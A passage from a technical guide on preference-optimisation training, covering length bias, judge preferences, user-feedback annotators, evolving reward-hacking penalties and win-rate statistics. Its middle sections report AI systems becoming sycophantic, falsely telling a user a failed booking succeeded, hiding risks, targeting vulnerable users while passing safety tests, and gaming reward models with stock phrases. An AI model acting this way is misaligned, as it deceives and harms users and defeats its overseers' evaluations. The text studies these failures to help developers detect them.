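| iLR-DPO | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

With the length term, responses averaged about 2,000 characters, and the raw and corrected win rates almost matched. Without the length term, iterative DPO looked much better than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2, even after the correction, but did worse on the other two benchmarks. Controlling length didn't protect other abilities, as the final iLR-DPO model scored 65.8% on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, down from the starting model's 72.0%.

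A developer can also correct for length in other parts of training. Chen and colleagues put DICE's penalty into the labels, so they can tune it without repeated training runs. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, instead changes the implicit reward. It averages the log-ratio over a response's tokens rather than summing it, and uses a $\beta$ of 5. A 50-token response therefore gets the same implicit reward as in ordinary DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1, and a 500-token response gets the same as with a $\beta$ of 0.01.

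Averaging doesn't always help. In tests added to *SimPO* (2024), it raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% for a Mistral model whose training pairs strongly favoured long responses. For another Mistral model, it lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%.

To correct for length, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the version of each chat policy with the highest length-normalised reward on about 470 held-out prompts. A developer who copies this should check how the normalisation treats negative scores, which are common because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If a 200-token response and a 400-token response both score −4, simple division gives −0.02 and −0.01 per token, so it would favour the longer one. The selection also used the reward model that had trained the policy, so it could not correct for that model's other errors.

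Removing length bias doesn't remove over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the fall may have become worse.

### When the judge prefers short answers

Corrections that assume the annotator prefers longer responses can miss a preference for shorter ones. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a small Chinese model's essays sound less like typical AI text. The model wrote eight essays for each of 32 prompts, and a language-model judge compared them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Qian then trained the model with DPO on the pairs where the two verdicts agreed. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, but the judge had picked the shorter essay in 68% of those pairs.

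| Training | Median length in characters | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | – |
| DPO on 89 pairs | 151 | 83.3% |
| DPO on 240 pairs | 75 | not tested |
| DPO on 90 pairs of nearly equal length | 121 | not tested |
| DPO on 240 pairs, likelihood weight 0.3 | 173 | not tested |
| DPO on 240 pairs, likelihood weight 0.1 | 156 | 77.1% |

Balancing lengths across the whole dataset didn't stop the shortening. Even pairs that differed by no more than 30 characters led to shorter essays, probably because a conversational style tends to be brief. The repair was an extra term that rewards the policy for making the chosen essay likely:

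$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y^+|} \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

DPO alone trains the policy to write shorter essays without indicating how short they should be. The chosen essays have ordinary lengths, so adding a term that makes them more likely pulls the policy back towards those lengths. At a weight of 0.3, the term also removed much of the improvement in style, but at 0.1 the improvement remained. A similar term made no difference in the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues.

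These were separate runs from the same starting model, so they don't show length falling from round to round. Each resembles a single round of iterative DPO, with an AI annotator judging the model's own responses. More rounds with the same annotator would probably continue the trend, but Qian didn't test this. Each win rate comes from only 24 comparisons, too few to show whether the repaired model was better or worse than the one trained on 89 pairs.

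### Users as annotators

Flattery and deception are harder to detect than length, which is easy to count, and they can do more harm. Both can earn a model good ratings from the people it is talking to.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

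The update had introduced an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

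The checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those required for release tested for it. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so its judges were much like the people whose feedback produced the new reward signal. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

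This case partly resembles online preference optimisation. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning in which the model writes responses and several reward signals score them, so the model was trained on its own current responses. But the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from conversations with released models, which were probably older versions of the policy. This is closer to using a reward model built from old labels than to having users judge each new batch. It also wasn't a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

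*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a setup much closer to iterative preference optimisation. In each round, the latest policy talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up to especially good conversations and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. The policy then trained on those ratings with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad mark for each response. The starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training.

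Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style chats, the policy encouraged users who wanted to use drugs, steal or act violently.
- When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about a harmful action, it left out the risks.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with extreme views.

The policy could also learn to single out vulnerable users. When only 2% of users in the therapy chats rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave about the same results after this training as before it.

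The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the safety tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead.

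Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. With ordinary annotators, the policy usually has no information about who will judge a response, so it can exploit only errors that most annotators share. A developer who trains on feedback from users, or who includes information about them in the prompt, loses this protection.

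### Penalties that follow the policy

A fixed list of forbidden behaviours would not have anticipated the move from lying to dissuasion. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, update the list during training. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward-model scores. It looks for flaws in the ones that training is reinforcing.
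2. It can add one new penalty to the list, described precisely enough to check on a single response.
3. A smaller model checks every new response against the list.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

The training reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

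where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise.

They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on creative writing. MindEval scores counselling from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench scores writing from 0 to 100:

| | MindEval, best | MindEval, final | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
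| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The patterns also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score directly.

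Retraining the reward model did not fix this when Baldo and colleagues tried it. They built about 15,000 pairs that marked the exploited behaviours as bad and added them to the original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs (78.6% against 78.5%), and the policy exploited it too, mostly through different behaviours.

The counselling result doesn't depend on the judge. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, but two other judges found a similar or larger advantage late in training. It is less clear which part of the method matters. The comparison runs had no help from a large language model, so using GLM 5.2 directly as the annotator might also have worked. Stopping at the best version would have recovered nearly three quarters of the final gap in both tasks, but a developer can find that version only by evaluating throughout the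 run.

Baldo and colleagues trained with a variant of GRPO, not DPO. An online DPO run could in principle subtract the same penalties before choosing the best and worst responses, but they didn't test this.

### How precise a win rate is

Many of the differences in this field are only a few points, so a developer needs to know how large a difference could be chance. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the 95% interval is roughly

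$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate of 55% on 500 prompts has a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 59.4%. The policy is probably better than its opponent, but the advantage could be negligible. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts. A developer needs about 780 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, but only about 50 to have the same chance of detecting one of 70%.

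It is better to have the judge compare two policies' responses directly than to compare the policies through a shared opponent, which is less precise. If each policy has a win rate near 55% against that opponent on 500 separate prompts, the difference between their win rates has a margin of error of about 6 points.

These intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for random variation between training runs. Suppose three runs with different random seeds have win rates of 52%, 55% and 58%. The average is 55%, but with only three runs the 95% interval for the method's win rate is about 7.5 points either way. More prompts would barely narrow it, because most of the variation comes from training. Neither kind of interval accounts for the judge's bias.

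### An evaluation protocol

1. **Set limits before training.** Choose an acceptable range for response length and the largest acceptable loss on each benchmark. Qian's length limit caught the collapse to 75 characters before anyone spent time on comparing the essays. Keep one set of prompts for choosing a version of the policy and another for the final result.
2. **Use a judge from another model family.** It should be unrelated to the annotator and the policy, because related models may share errors, as a policy that labels its own responses does. Show it each pair in both orders.
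3. **Control for length.** Report the average length and the raw win rate next to the length-corrected one. If the two win rates differ widely, read some of the responses.
4. **Test other abilities.** Run benchmarks for mathematics, coding and knowledge before and after training. Chat training can destroy skill in mathematics, and win rates can rise while benchmark scores fall.
5. **Ask people about a sample.** Two hundred random pairs give an interval of about 7 points either way. Add some pairs on which the annotator and the held-out judge disagree, since these are likely to show what the annotator overrates, but leave them out of the win rate. Give the raters time to check facts, or they may reward the same confident errors.
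6. **Repeat the run.** Use at least three seeds for any claim that one method is better than another, and report every run, including failures.
7. **Test behaviours the annotator was never asked about.** Check whether the policy agrees with a user who is wrong, admits when a tool has failed and warns about risks. Count the most common openings and phrases over a thousand responses, because a habit like starting with "Okay" looks harmless in any single one.

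The last check should use prompts like those in training and report results separately for different kinds of user. If a policy behaves badly only with a vulnerable 2% of users, the average score falls by at most two points. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of those users.
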